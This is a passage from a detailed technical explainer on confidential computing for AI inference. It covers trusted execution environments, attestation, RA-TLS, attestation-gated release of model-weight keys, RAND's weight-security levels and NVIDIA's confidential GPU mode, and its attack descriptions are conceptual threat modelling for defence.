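# Confidential computing and microservice architectures for protecting AI data and model weights

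## What is being protected, from whom, and how trusted hardware works

Confidential computing is the protection of data while a computer is processing it. Encryption already protects data at rest on a disk and in transit over a network, but a program has to decrypt data before using it, and whoever controls the machine can then normally read the data in memory. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by running the computation inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area in which a program runs so that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter it. "Attested" means that the hardware can prove to a remote user which program is running there.

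An AI service must protect both what users type and receive and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows the model's architecture can run it. A provider can encrypt prompts on the network and weights on the disk, but the model produces its answer by multiplying the two together, layer after layer, and ordinary arithmetic needs unencrypted numbers. The computation therefore requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights, as the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic write in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). On a normal server, whoever runs the host (the physical machine and its managing software, including the hypervisor that runs virtual machines) has the same access.

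Two cryptographic methods allow computation without exposing the data to any one machine. Homomorphic encryption calculates directly on encrypted data, while secure multi-party computation divides the data among several computers, each holding a share that is useless alone. According to Microsoft, both methods can restrict what a program may calculate or make it much slower. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption could not yet handle AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

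### Three parties who do not trust one another

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference, which means running a trained model on an input. The model owner built the model, or adapted someone else's with private data, and wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, usually the end user, wants to hide prompts and answers. The service provider supplies the machines, either as bare infrastructure or as a finished inference service, and wants to be able to show the others that it cannot see what they are hiding.

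One company may play two of these roles, as when a developer serves its own model from its own data centre. The user's secret then needs protecting from the model's owner as well. Microsoft describes confidential inference as hiding requests and responses from the model developer, the service's operators and the cloud provider.

A system can protect the weights without protecting the prompts, or the reverse. For example, a developer might release its weights only to a TEE in a rented data centre, which keeps them from the provider, while the provider decrypts every prompt on arrival and passes it on unencrypted. Secrecy from outsiders is also not enough. A data owner has reason to check that the program inside the TEE does not log prompts or copy them elsewhere, since otherwise the data owner must trust whoever wrote the program. A model owner has reason to make the same check for weights.

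### Inside a TEE

Software cannot reliably protect itself from the software underneath it, because the lower layer controls the memory and processor time that the upper layer uses. TEEs put the protection in the processor instead. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) are a good example because they protect a whole virtual machine and Intel's white paper explains the mechanism in detail. A virtual machine that runs as a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

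The first ingredient is isolation, which means the processor blocks the hypervisor's attempts to use the CVM's private memory. The hypervisor still creates the CVM, allots memory to it and decides when it runs. It can also switch the CVM off, because TDX is designed to protect secrecy and integrity, not availability. When the CVM pauses, a small Intel-signed module saves the processor's registers in protected memory and clears them before the hypervisor regains control. Debugging tools stay disabled unless the CVM's creator authorised them at the start, and the attestation evidence records that choice.

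Isolation inside the processor does not protect the memory chips, which are separate parts on the circuit board. So the processor encrypts what it writes to them and decrypts what it reads back, using a key that it generates for that CVM alone and that no software can read. TDX uses 128-bit AES keys and attaches a 28-bit integrity code to each small block of memory. If someone has altered a block, the code no longer matches when the CVM reads it, and the hardware terminates the CVM. Software on the host that tries to read a protected block gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted contents.

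The plaintext now exists only inside the chip. Anything the CVM sends out, such as to a disk or network card, passes through ordinary shared memory, so the CVM's own software must encrypt it. Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so the boundary has to extend to them too. The host can still observe side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing and memory access patterns.

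### Measurement

Isolation protects whatever program is loaded, even a malicious one. The host loads the program, so it could substitute a different one. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that go into the TEE. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, and it is infeasible to find a second file with the same number.

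Software starts in stages, and one register can cover several of them by chaining:

new value = hash(old value, hash(next component))

In TDX, one register holds the measurement of the CVM's initial contents, and four more can be extended at run time, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2025). The run-time registers start at zero and use SHA-384, a hash function with a 384-bit output, according to the security firm enclaive's *Attestation Report*. Intel's firmware code (2025) hashes a component, extends the register with the result and adds an entry to a log.

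A toy example shows how the chaining works. Suppose the firmware hashes to 12, the operating-system kernel to 45, and the program that runs the model to 78. In place of a real outer hash, each step multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's number and keeps the last two digits. Now suppose someone alters the kernel slightly, so that its number becomes 46.

| Step | Original software | Altered kernel |
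|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Kernel | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, keep 29 | 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, keep 30 |
| Model program | 7 × 29 + 78 = 281, keep 81 | 7 × 30 + 78 = 288, keep 88 |

The model program is identical in both columns, but the final value is 88 instead of 81. Order also matters, since loading the model program before the original kernel gives 79. The toy version has a weakness that a real hash avoids. An attacker with the altered kernel could load a component numbered 71 next and return the value to 81, since 7 × 30 + 71 = 281. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find such a component. This is why later software cannot remove a measurement once the chip has recorded it, as Arthur and Challener write in *Platform Configuration Registers* about the same operation in an older security chip.

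A remote checker can learn from the final value only whether something changed. The log helps the checker find out what changed, and the checker tests the log by replaying its entries through the rule and comparing the result with the value in the register.

A weaker point is how much of the software a measurement covers. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that by default the hardware measures only a CVM's bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. Verifying the rest depends on each stage checking or measuring the next before starting it. To address this, they prefer confidential containers, in which the hardware measures a policy listing the hashes of permitted program images, and a measured component inside the CVM enforces the policy. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI found in its *Technical Position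 Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that customers could not attest the full start-up chain of a CVM on any cloud offering of the time, partly because the provider supplies the first firmware and often does not open it to review.

Even a complete measurement only identifies code. Someone still has to read the source and confirm that the running program was built from it, for instance by rebuilding the program and comparing the results.

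### Attestation and the random challenge

Attestation carries the measurement to someone who does not trust the host. The signed report rests on an attestation key, which the hardware protects and the chip's manufacturer vouches for. In outline, following the example protocol of the Confidential Computing Consortium and the details that Intel gives for TDX, an exchange goes like this:

1. The remote party, or verifier, sends a freshly generated random number, the challenge.
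2. Software in the CVM asks the hardware for a report and supplies the challenge for inclusion.
3. The processor assembles the report from the measurement registers, the version numbers of its own security firmware and the data that the CVM supplied.
4. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks that the report came from the same machine and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature back to the manufacturer's public key, then the challenge, the firmware versions and the measurement, and compares them with a list of values it accepts.

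The verifier sends secrets only after the TEE passes attestation. A model owner can automate this check with attestation-gated key release, which provides the key to the weights only to a TEE that passes.

The challenge is needed because an old report's signature remains valid. An attacker could record a genuine report on Monday, replace the software on Tuesday, and present Monday's report on Wednesday. The verifier would reject it because it would not contain the random number generated for Wednesday's check. Timestamps are an alternative, but many TEEs lack a reliable clock, according to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body. Random numbers are the common choice in current practice, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026).

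Even a fresh report tells the verifier only that the hardware signed these values after the challenge was created. The values may date from start-up, and an attacker may subvert the program a second after the report is signed. The scheme also depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign whatever measurement the verifier expects, together with a fresh challenge.

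### Tying the report to a connection

Checking that a report is genuine and fresh does not prove that the user's network connection ends in the TEE that produced the report. An attacker's machine in the middle could forward the challenge to the real TEE, return the real report, and then receive the user's prompt itself.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used for ordinary web traffic, authenticates the other end's network identity but gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind it (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*). The user needs to verify both the identity and the software and hardware, and both checks must apply to the same machine.

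RA-TLS builds attestation into the setup of an encrypted connection. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues designed it at Intel and described it in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). When the protected program starts, it generates a new public and private key pair, and the private key never leaves the TEE. The program puts a hash of the public key into its attestation report, which the hardware signs. The program then places this evidence in an extra field of its TLS certificate, the document that a server presents at the start of every secure connection. The connecting client verifies the report and confirms that the hash matches the certificate's key. The TLS exchange then proves that the other end holds the private key, so a machine in the middle that has only copied the certificate cannot complete the exchange.

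The design does not change the TLS protocol, and the Intel group built it for three existing TLS libraries. It also works in both directions, so two programs can check each other before exchanging data, which is important in a system with many parts.

Since 2018, researchers have found that the binding is weaker than it appears. A TLS server uses a reusable key to prove its identity and a temporary key for each session, and RA-TLS attests only the reusable one. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who steals the reusable key can therefore impersonate the TEE from ordinary hardware, relaying requests to the genuine service so that the answers look right. The paper proposes attesting the session key instead and withholding the client's data until the check succeeds. In the paper's tests, this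 design completed small requests in less than half the time of one that wraps one encrypted tunnel in another.

Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports that formal analysis found diversion attacks on RA-TLS, and that follow-up work found relay attacks on related designs, some of which are already in production. The resulting public vulnerability notice has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. An IETF working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, is charged with writing a standard that binds fresh evidence to each connection. The principle of RA-TLS still holds, but much of its security depends on which key the hardware attests and for how long.

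### How much has to be trusted

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw in any part of it can break that protection. In an ordinary cloud, it includes the host's operating system and hypervisor as well as the customer's own software. TEEs shrink it by an amount that depends on where the hardware sets the boundary between trusted and untrusted components.

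Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which date from 2015, isolate part of a single program in an enclave. The enclave has no direct access to the operating system, so developers must split the application in two and pass data carefully between the parts. This keeps the protected code small enough for a person to review. Many developers avoid the rewriting by putting the whole application in the enclave with a substitute for the operating system, but ANSSI notes that this loses the benefit. SGX also performs poorly with programs that need a lot of memory and does not support GPUs, which nearly rules it out for large models.

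CVMs, such as those of TDX and of AMD's SEV-SNP, draw the line around an entire virtual machine.

| | Ordinary virtual machine | Process-level TEE (SGX) | CVM (TDX, SEV-SNP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Trusted | Outside | Outside |
| Customer-side software that must be correct | Guest operating system and applications | Enclave code and its libraries | Virtual firmware, guest operating system and applications |
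| Work to move an existing program | None | Split it, or add a substitute operating system | Little or none |

AI workloads mostly use CVMs because existing software runs in them with little change and a CVM can connect to a protected GPU. The drawback is that the boundary then contains a full guest operating system, including drivers written on the assumption that the hardware was trustworthy. The two types also overlap, since TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its reports, so a TDX user depends on SGX too.

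Customers can also enlarge the trusted computing base without noticing. Cloud applications commonly use the provider's services for logins, databases and encryption keys. ANSSI argues that when those services handle the user's data, the trusted computing base becomes the provider's entire environment, which removes most of the TEE's benefit.

### Splitting a system into services

Another way to limit the damage from a flaw is to give each piece of software access to less data. An application can be split into microservices, which are small programs that run separately and communicate over a network. A chat service might have four: a gateway that checks the customer's account, a worker that runs the model, a billing service, and a key management service (KMS), which holds encryption keys and controls who may use them. Billing requires the amount of text the model processed but not the text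 itself, so the billing service can run without holding prompts or model weights, and an attacker who takes it over won't find them there.

In a microservice architecture, each service holds fewer secrets, but there are more connections and credentials to protect. Four services can have up to six links between them, and ten can have up to 45. The two services on each link need a way to recognise each other, and often need a password, token or certificate that someone can steal. Gateways and routing rules also become targets. If the user's TLS connection ends at the gateway, the gateway can read the prompt, unless the user's software has also encrypted the prompt so that only the worker can decrypt it.

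Services can use attestation to recognise one another. In Guo and colleagues' system for training a model across several organisations, each program carries a list of acceptable measurements and checks every program that connects against it. This creates a circular dependency if the coordinator's measurement includes its list of acceptable clients and each client's measurement includes its list of acceptable coordinators, because neither measurement can be finalised before the other. Guo and colleagues avoided this by leaving the clients' lists out of the clients' attestation. Clients can still inspect the coordinator's rules before handing over data, which is the check that matters most to them.

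### Six attackers

"Secure" means little until someone names the attacker. The chip's manufacturer is a possible one, but every TEE takes its good conduct for granted, because it vouches for the keys on which attestation rests. That leaves six who matter for an AI service:

- **Cloud administrator.** An employee of the company that owns the servers, with authority to create, alter and stop virtual machines and, on an ordinary host, to read their memory.
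- **Compromised host.** An outsider who has taken over the hypervisor or the host's operating system, perhaps by breaking out of a neighbouring customer's virtual machine. The technical powers are much the same as the administrator's.
- **Person with physical access.** Someone who can open the server, read or rewrite its memory chips, and attach equipment to the wiring between components.
- **Insider at the service's operator.** A member of staff at the company that builds or runs the AI service, who may be able to change the program, the system that builds it, or the rules for releasing keys.
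- **Thief of credentials.** Someone with a stolen password, access token or cloud account, who logs in as a legitimate user or administrator would.
- **Ordinary paying user.** A customer with no access beyond the public interface, who sends prompts and keeps the answers. That is enough to attempt model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its outputs.

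## Anthropic and Pattern Labs: giving encrypted weights only to verified machines

A developer that rents servers can protect its weights from cloud administrators and from intruders on the host by releasing the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic published a reference design for this, in which the weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage and a key management service (KMS) controls the key. The paper gives principles for building such a system and does not describe one that Anthropic runs.

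### Two secrets, two routes

The design aims to keep both users' data and the model confidential. The two need separate treatment because prompts and weights move through the system differently.

Weights have a single owner, who can encrypt them once, long before anyone uses the model. After they arrive in the TEE, they never have to leave it. Prompts, by contrast, come from many users, a little at a time, and each one needs an answer. An AI service may add material to a prompt from stored documents, a cache of earlier prompts or outside tools, and the designer has to protect each of those routes too.

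The owner's KMS checks the TEE before releasing the key to the weights, but a user who trusts neither the owner nor the provider needs to check the TEE independently. The user's software can verify the TEE's attestation report and encrypt the prompt with a public key in the report, or it can encrypt the prompt through a KMS whose policy lets only the approved TEE decrypt it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a request to Claude, Anthropic's model. An API server first turns the text into tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and handles most of the request's logic. An inference server then runs the model. Both servers need to read the prompt, but only the inference server needs the weights, so securing it is enough to protect the weights while they are in use. Protecting the prompts also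 requires securing the API server, which Anthropic called equally important but left outside the scope of the post.

### How the key reaches the TEE

The release of the weights goes in this order:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage, which can be less secure than the TEE because the files are unreadable without the key.
2. The service provider's software starts a loader inside a TEE. The loader is a generic program that can decrypt and run many different models, and it contains no secrets of its own. The encrypted weights are copied in.
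3. The loader sends the KMS an attestation report that contains a temporary public key. The matching private key exists only in the TEE.
4. The KMS checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with its policy.
5. If the check succeeds, the KMS encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the key and decrypts the weights in the TEE's protected memory.

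The TEE in this design has no network connection of its own, so the host handles every message between the loader and the KMS through a tunnel. The temporary key stops the host from learning anything useful from these messages. As with RA-TLS, the signed report authenticates the key, so the host cannot substitute its own. Replaying an old report would not help the host, because decrypting the KMS's answer would require a private key that only the earlier TEE ever held.

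The weights of a large model can run to terabytes, so the KMS does not decrypt them itself. The owner normally uses envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a key encryption key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The key encryption key stays in the KMS.

As a toy example, suppose the weights are the numbers 31, 41 and 59, and encryption means adding a key and keeping the last two digits. With a data key of 27, the encrypted weights are 58, 68 and 86. Encrypting the data key with a key encryption key of 60 gives the wrapped data key, 27 + 60 = 87.

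| Place | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | Encrypted weights 58, 68, 86 and wrapped data key 87 |
| KMS | Key encryption key 60 |
| TEE, after the release | Data key 27 and weights 31, 41, 59 |

The loader sends 87 to the KMS along with its attestation report. The KMS subtracts 60, encrypts the resulting 27 for the loader's temporary key and returns it. The loader subtracts 27 from each stored number. A thief who copies everything in storage gets neither 27 nor 60. The thief could try all hundred possible keys in this toy version, but trying every key is infeasible against a real cipher such as AES-GCM.

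The owner can also change the outer key without re-encrypting the weights. If the owner replaces 60 with 15, the KMS rewraps the data key as 27 + 15 = 42. This doesn't help if the data key itself leaks, since a thief who has 27 can still read any copy of the old files. There is also a limit to how much data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to reach it if an owner reuses a key across many models.

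Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a commercial use of the same mechanism. A company that has spent millions of dollars training a specialised model wants to license it to a customer who will run it on their own infrastructure. The customer stores the encrypted weights, but the key goes only to a CVM running a specified version of the serving program. The policy also covers the program's start-up options, so a CVM running the specified version with the wrong options does not receive the key.

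### Three places for the key service

A thief who gets the KMS to accept a request doesn't need to find the key. The security of the weights therefore depends on who can change the KMS's rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS.

The cloud provider's own KMS is the most convenient choice, since some of these services can already check a TEE's attestation. The paper illustrates the danger with an attack on a model owner who keeps everything on Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the KMS key that protects them. The key's policy allows only the approved TEE to decrypt, so the attacker edits the policy to grant itself access and then uses the KMS to decrypt the weights. The attack works without breaking the TEE's isolation or forging an attestation report. The cloud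 provider could also bypass the policy, because it operates the KMS, even though it is one of the parties the design is supposed to exclude.

A model owner can instead run its own KMS, either on its premises or with a different cloud company. Someone who steals an account at the hosting provider then gains no control over the key. According to the paper, this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong because an administrator at the model owner could still change the KMS's rules or have their password stolen by someone who would. The owner also has the difficult engineering work of protecting the keys, securing a connection over an outside network and writing the code that validates attestation reports. A mistake in that code could let a malicious program obtain the key.

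The last option is to run the KMS inside the TEE alongside the loader. The TEE generates the key and the key never leaves it, so there is no policy for an outside administrator to edit. But some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage and no reproducible source of secret random numbers, so the KMS would have to keep the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down. If the host switched that TEE off, the key would be lost unless another TEE had a copy.

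| Location of the KMS | Who could still obtain the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's service | The provider, or anyone who can edit the key's policy | Little extra engineering, but the provider must be trusted |
| Model owner's machine | The owner's administrators, or someone who takes over that machine | Building a secure KMS and checking attestation correctly |
| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE or finds a flaw in its software | Keeping the key when the TEE stops |

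The paper recommends logging every decryption, wherever the KMS runs. For especially dangerous models, it suggests keeping the KMS offline except when the service needs the weights. Keeping it offline is practical if machines start rarely. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once at start-up and adds no delay to individual requests. But a large service starts and stops machines all the time, as Confidential AI points out, so it would need its KMS available for much of the day.

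### Who checks the loader, and who builds it

The loader handles both secrets unencrypted, and a measurement only identifies a program, so the model owner and the user both depend on someone reading the loader's source code. Publishing that code reveals little, since a generic loader contains no details of any model. The loader cannot safely contain secrets in any case, because others can inspect the program file before it enters the TEE.

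Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the model owner and the service provider can either share the source code only with each other, so that each can check it for leaks of its own secrets, or publish it so that users can audit it too.

Even a thorough audit of the source code fails if one party controls the build, the step that turns the code into the program that runs. A model owner who controlled the build could add a function that reveals prompts, and a service provider could add one that reveals weights. The published source would not show the added function, and the altered program would still produce a genuine attestation report.

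The paper's main answer is a reproducible build. One party builds the loader and publishes the file. The others build it from the same source, check that the results match and discard their copies. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container image (a package of the program and the files it needs) and preparing that image for the TEE. A timestamp inserted at any stage would change the hash. If a reproducible build is not possible, the parties can use binary-analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this gives weaker assurance because an analyst can overlook a small change. They can also adopt a loader from an outside project that others have already checked.

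If all three parties download the same sabotaged library, they will build identical sabotaged loaders, so matching builds do not reveal problems in shared components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the loader requires. They also cite a 2016 conference talk on SGX, whose speakers showed that tools for building enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them during the download.

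### Flaws in the parts and flaws in the assembly

The paper distinguishes systemic risks, which come with the components a system relies on, from introduced risks, which its builders create through their design and configuration. Systemic risks include side channels in the processor, flaws in the hypervisor, stolen attestation keys, breakthroughs against the ciphers it uses, flaws in the GPU or other accelerator, and flaws that an attacker has planted at a supplier. A model owner can do little about these risks beyond installing patches quickly and, for the most sensitive models, paying specialists to search for unknown flaws.

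The policy-edit attack is an introduced risk. Another is leaving the TEE's debug mode available, which lets an attacker watch the program as it runs. A third is leaving an old, flawed version of the loader approved. Suppose engineers replace version 1 because of a flaw but forget to remove its measurement from the KMS policy. An attacker who controls the host can start version 1 again. The KMS releases the key because the attestation report is genuine and the measurement is still approved, and the attacker then exploits the flaw to take the weights. The paper calls this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

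This attack also shows that a risk can move from one category to the other. A hardware flaw begins as a systemic risk, but it becomes an introduced risk if the owner's KMS still accepts unpatched machines after the manufacturer has published a fix.

Encrypted weights are also worth stealing, because an attacker can keep a copy for years and wait for someone to compromise the KMS or break the cipher. Cheap storage with loose access rules therefore carries some risk even when the encryption is sound.

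### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND focused on weights because stealing them saves an attacker nearly all the cost of a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

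| Security level | Attackers it should usually withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 when suitable hardware is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three conditions: the TEE must resist physical attacks; it must generate and store the key to the weights internally, which in effect requires the KMS to run inside the TEE; and it must run only code that has been fixed in advance, audited and signed. The owner of a model at these levels might also want to deny its own staff access to the weights from the start of training, either by training inside a TEE or by destroying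 every unencrypted copy once the model is ready.

SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that, according to RAND, hardware able to decrypt weights for use without ever releasing them might take five years to deploy. RAND also considered it infeasible at the time to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

The most detailed follow-up so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists. The group plans for attackers equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It began with measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

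The draft requires accelerators to protect weights even when the host is compromised or someone physically attacks the hardware. The accelerator controls whether the host can read its memory. It stores keys in a dedicated component that the host cannot reach, and it proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built in. Links between accelerators carry encrypted data, and tamper protection covers the cores and memory where the weights are unencrypted.

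Commercial hardware does not yet meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU, and the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Current accelerators also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base and attests the sequence of tasks as well as the code. These gaps are a reason to be cautious about RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later security guide that lists Intel's and AMD's TEEs among off-the-shelf options and repeats another company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

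TEEs are also only one layer of the draft standard. The standard keeps the machines that hold the weights in an isolated part of a network with no outside connections, and uses hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company using AI to automate its own research. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design can serve customers over the internet, so following that design would not by itself bring a public AI service to SL5.

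Two other publications leave the levels for weights unchanged. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate levels for the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which a thief can sometimes learn from a brief conversation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's original report, calls for a national effort to reach the top level.

### What the laboratories report using

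Anthropic's 2025 post comes closest to a plan for a real system. Most of the inference server would run outside the trusted area, where engineers could change it often without endangering the weights. A small loader would run on a separate virtual machine and accept only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which would ensure that several engineers had reviewed the code. Anthropic described this work as early and said it was too soon to predict what features would follow.

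The plan was also weaker than the reference design in two ways. First, the technology for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, so Anthropic intended to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre, and a malicious provider was still a threat. Second, Anthropic would control the build, so users would have to trust its internal review. Anthropic said it was exploring systems in which other parties would validate the code and run independent key servers, which would address the second problem.

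Anthropic's later publications do not report that the system has gone into use. A month before the paper, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger safeguards for its models, including protection of their weights. (Anthropic's safety levels do not correspond to RAND's.) In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect weights under this standard. They include limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access, hardware security keys for logging in and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Some of these would make the policy-edit attack harder, but none of the ten is a TEE. Anthropic redacted parts of the report and may use measures that it did not list. It said the standard was not meant to stop state attackers with novel techniques or insiders with access to systems that process weights.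 RAND recommends confidential computing to protect against those attackers.

In the same month Anthropic considered studying whether it could adopt confidential computing throughout model development. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's security and safety plans, lists this study among several candidate projects. By April the company had chosen two others, a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a method for proving which weights produced an output.

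Both prototypes were working by October 2026, according to Anthropic's current roadmap. The second runs on production traffic and can help detect whether someone has secretly altered or replaced a model, but it does not hide the weights from the host. Anthropic had doubted in May that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but the roadmap included plans to deploy inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Network isolation does not protect the weights from whoever operates the machine, so this would also fall short of the 2025 design. Anthropic also added goals for physical and platform security as it builds more of its own data centres, where it would depend less on a cloud provider's good conduct.

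Cohere, another model developer, does offer confidential inference as a product. Its Model Vault Encrypted runs models in a CVM and uses an Intel service to check attestation, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the aim as keeping prompts and responses from the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself. This is evidence that Cohere has deployed the part of the idea that protects user data, but not that it withholds weights from unverified machines.

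## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: how they work and what they cost

Attestation-gated key release puts the decrypted weights in a CVM's protected memory, which is part of the CPU's memory. The GPU that runs the model is a separate device with its own firmware and memory, and it connects to the CPU through PCIe, the standard wiring for add-on devices.

A protected CPU does not also protect the GPU. By default, it blocks every device from the CVM's private memory, so the GPU can fetch data only from memory that the CVM shares with the host. The host could copy any unencrypted weights stored there, and someone with access to the wiring could record them on their way to the GPU. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack called Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network without any loss from recorded PCIe traffic.

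NVIDIA therefore built a confidential mode that brings the GPU inside the CVM's boundary. The mode first appeared in Hopper chips, which include the H100. It works only alongside a CVM on a suitable Intel or AMD processor, according to the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

### One block of weights and one prompt

Before any secret moves, the CVM and the GPU have to establish trust in each other:

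1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver in the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret session key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared key over a line that others can read.
3. The GPU produces an attestation report, signed with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacturing. A verifier checks this report together with the CPU's. NVIDIA runs a service that compares the measurements with known good values, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.
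4. If both reports pass, the model owner's key service can send the CVM the key to the weights, and the GPU can start running programs.

All of this assumes that nobody can forge the reports, and the TEE.fail attack later found a way to do so.

To load a block of weights onto the GPU, the CVM first decrypts it with the released key, so the block is briefly readable in the CVM's private memory. The driver then encrypts the block again with the session key, using 256-bit AES-GCM, and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both the CVM and the GPU can use. The host can read the buffer but finds only encrypted data. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and stores it in its own memory, where it stays for as long as the service runs.

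Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the same block is encrypted differently each time it is sent. If the host records message 7 and resends it to the GPU in place of message 8, the integrity check fails.

A prompt follows the same route. It arrives encrypted at the CVM, which decrypts it, converts it to tokens and passes them to the GPU through the bounce buffer. The commands that specify the GPU's calculations are encrypted too. The GPU computes the next token and sends it back through the buffer, and the CVM encrypts the answer for the user.

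The weights, the prompt and the answer are plaintext inside the GPU. The H100 does not encrypt its main memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Sources disagree about whether the next generation, Blackwell, does. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, says that Blackwell adds memory encryption. Jain and colleagues write that both generations only control access to the memory, because the GPU reads the weights for every token and encryption would slow it down too much. NVIDIA aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as tapping the PCIe wiring, but does not try to stop sophisticated ones.

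CloakLM is a software defence for that remaining plaintext. Serving software normally stores weights in large continuous regions and reads them in a predictable order, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them over the GPU's physical memory. It also shapes PCIe traffic to leave less spare bandwidth for an attacker. The authorised program uses a map to find the weights and runs at close to normal speed. Someone who copies the memory without the map gets only fragments, but the weight values are still readable, and an attacker who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor can obtain the map. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM could therefore supplement confidential mode against someone probing the hardware, but it can't replace it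 against a hostile host.

Confidential mode also restricts debugging and monitoring of the GPU. The chip disables its hardware debugging port, limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health information, and turns off performance counters, whose values could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA offers a separate development mode with the counters on, so a verifier has to confirm that the GPU is in full confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), who reconstructed the design of NVIDIA's system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, call it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

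### Links between GPUs

Models too large for one GPU have to run on several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs. These results derive from the prompt, so they need protection too.

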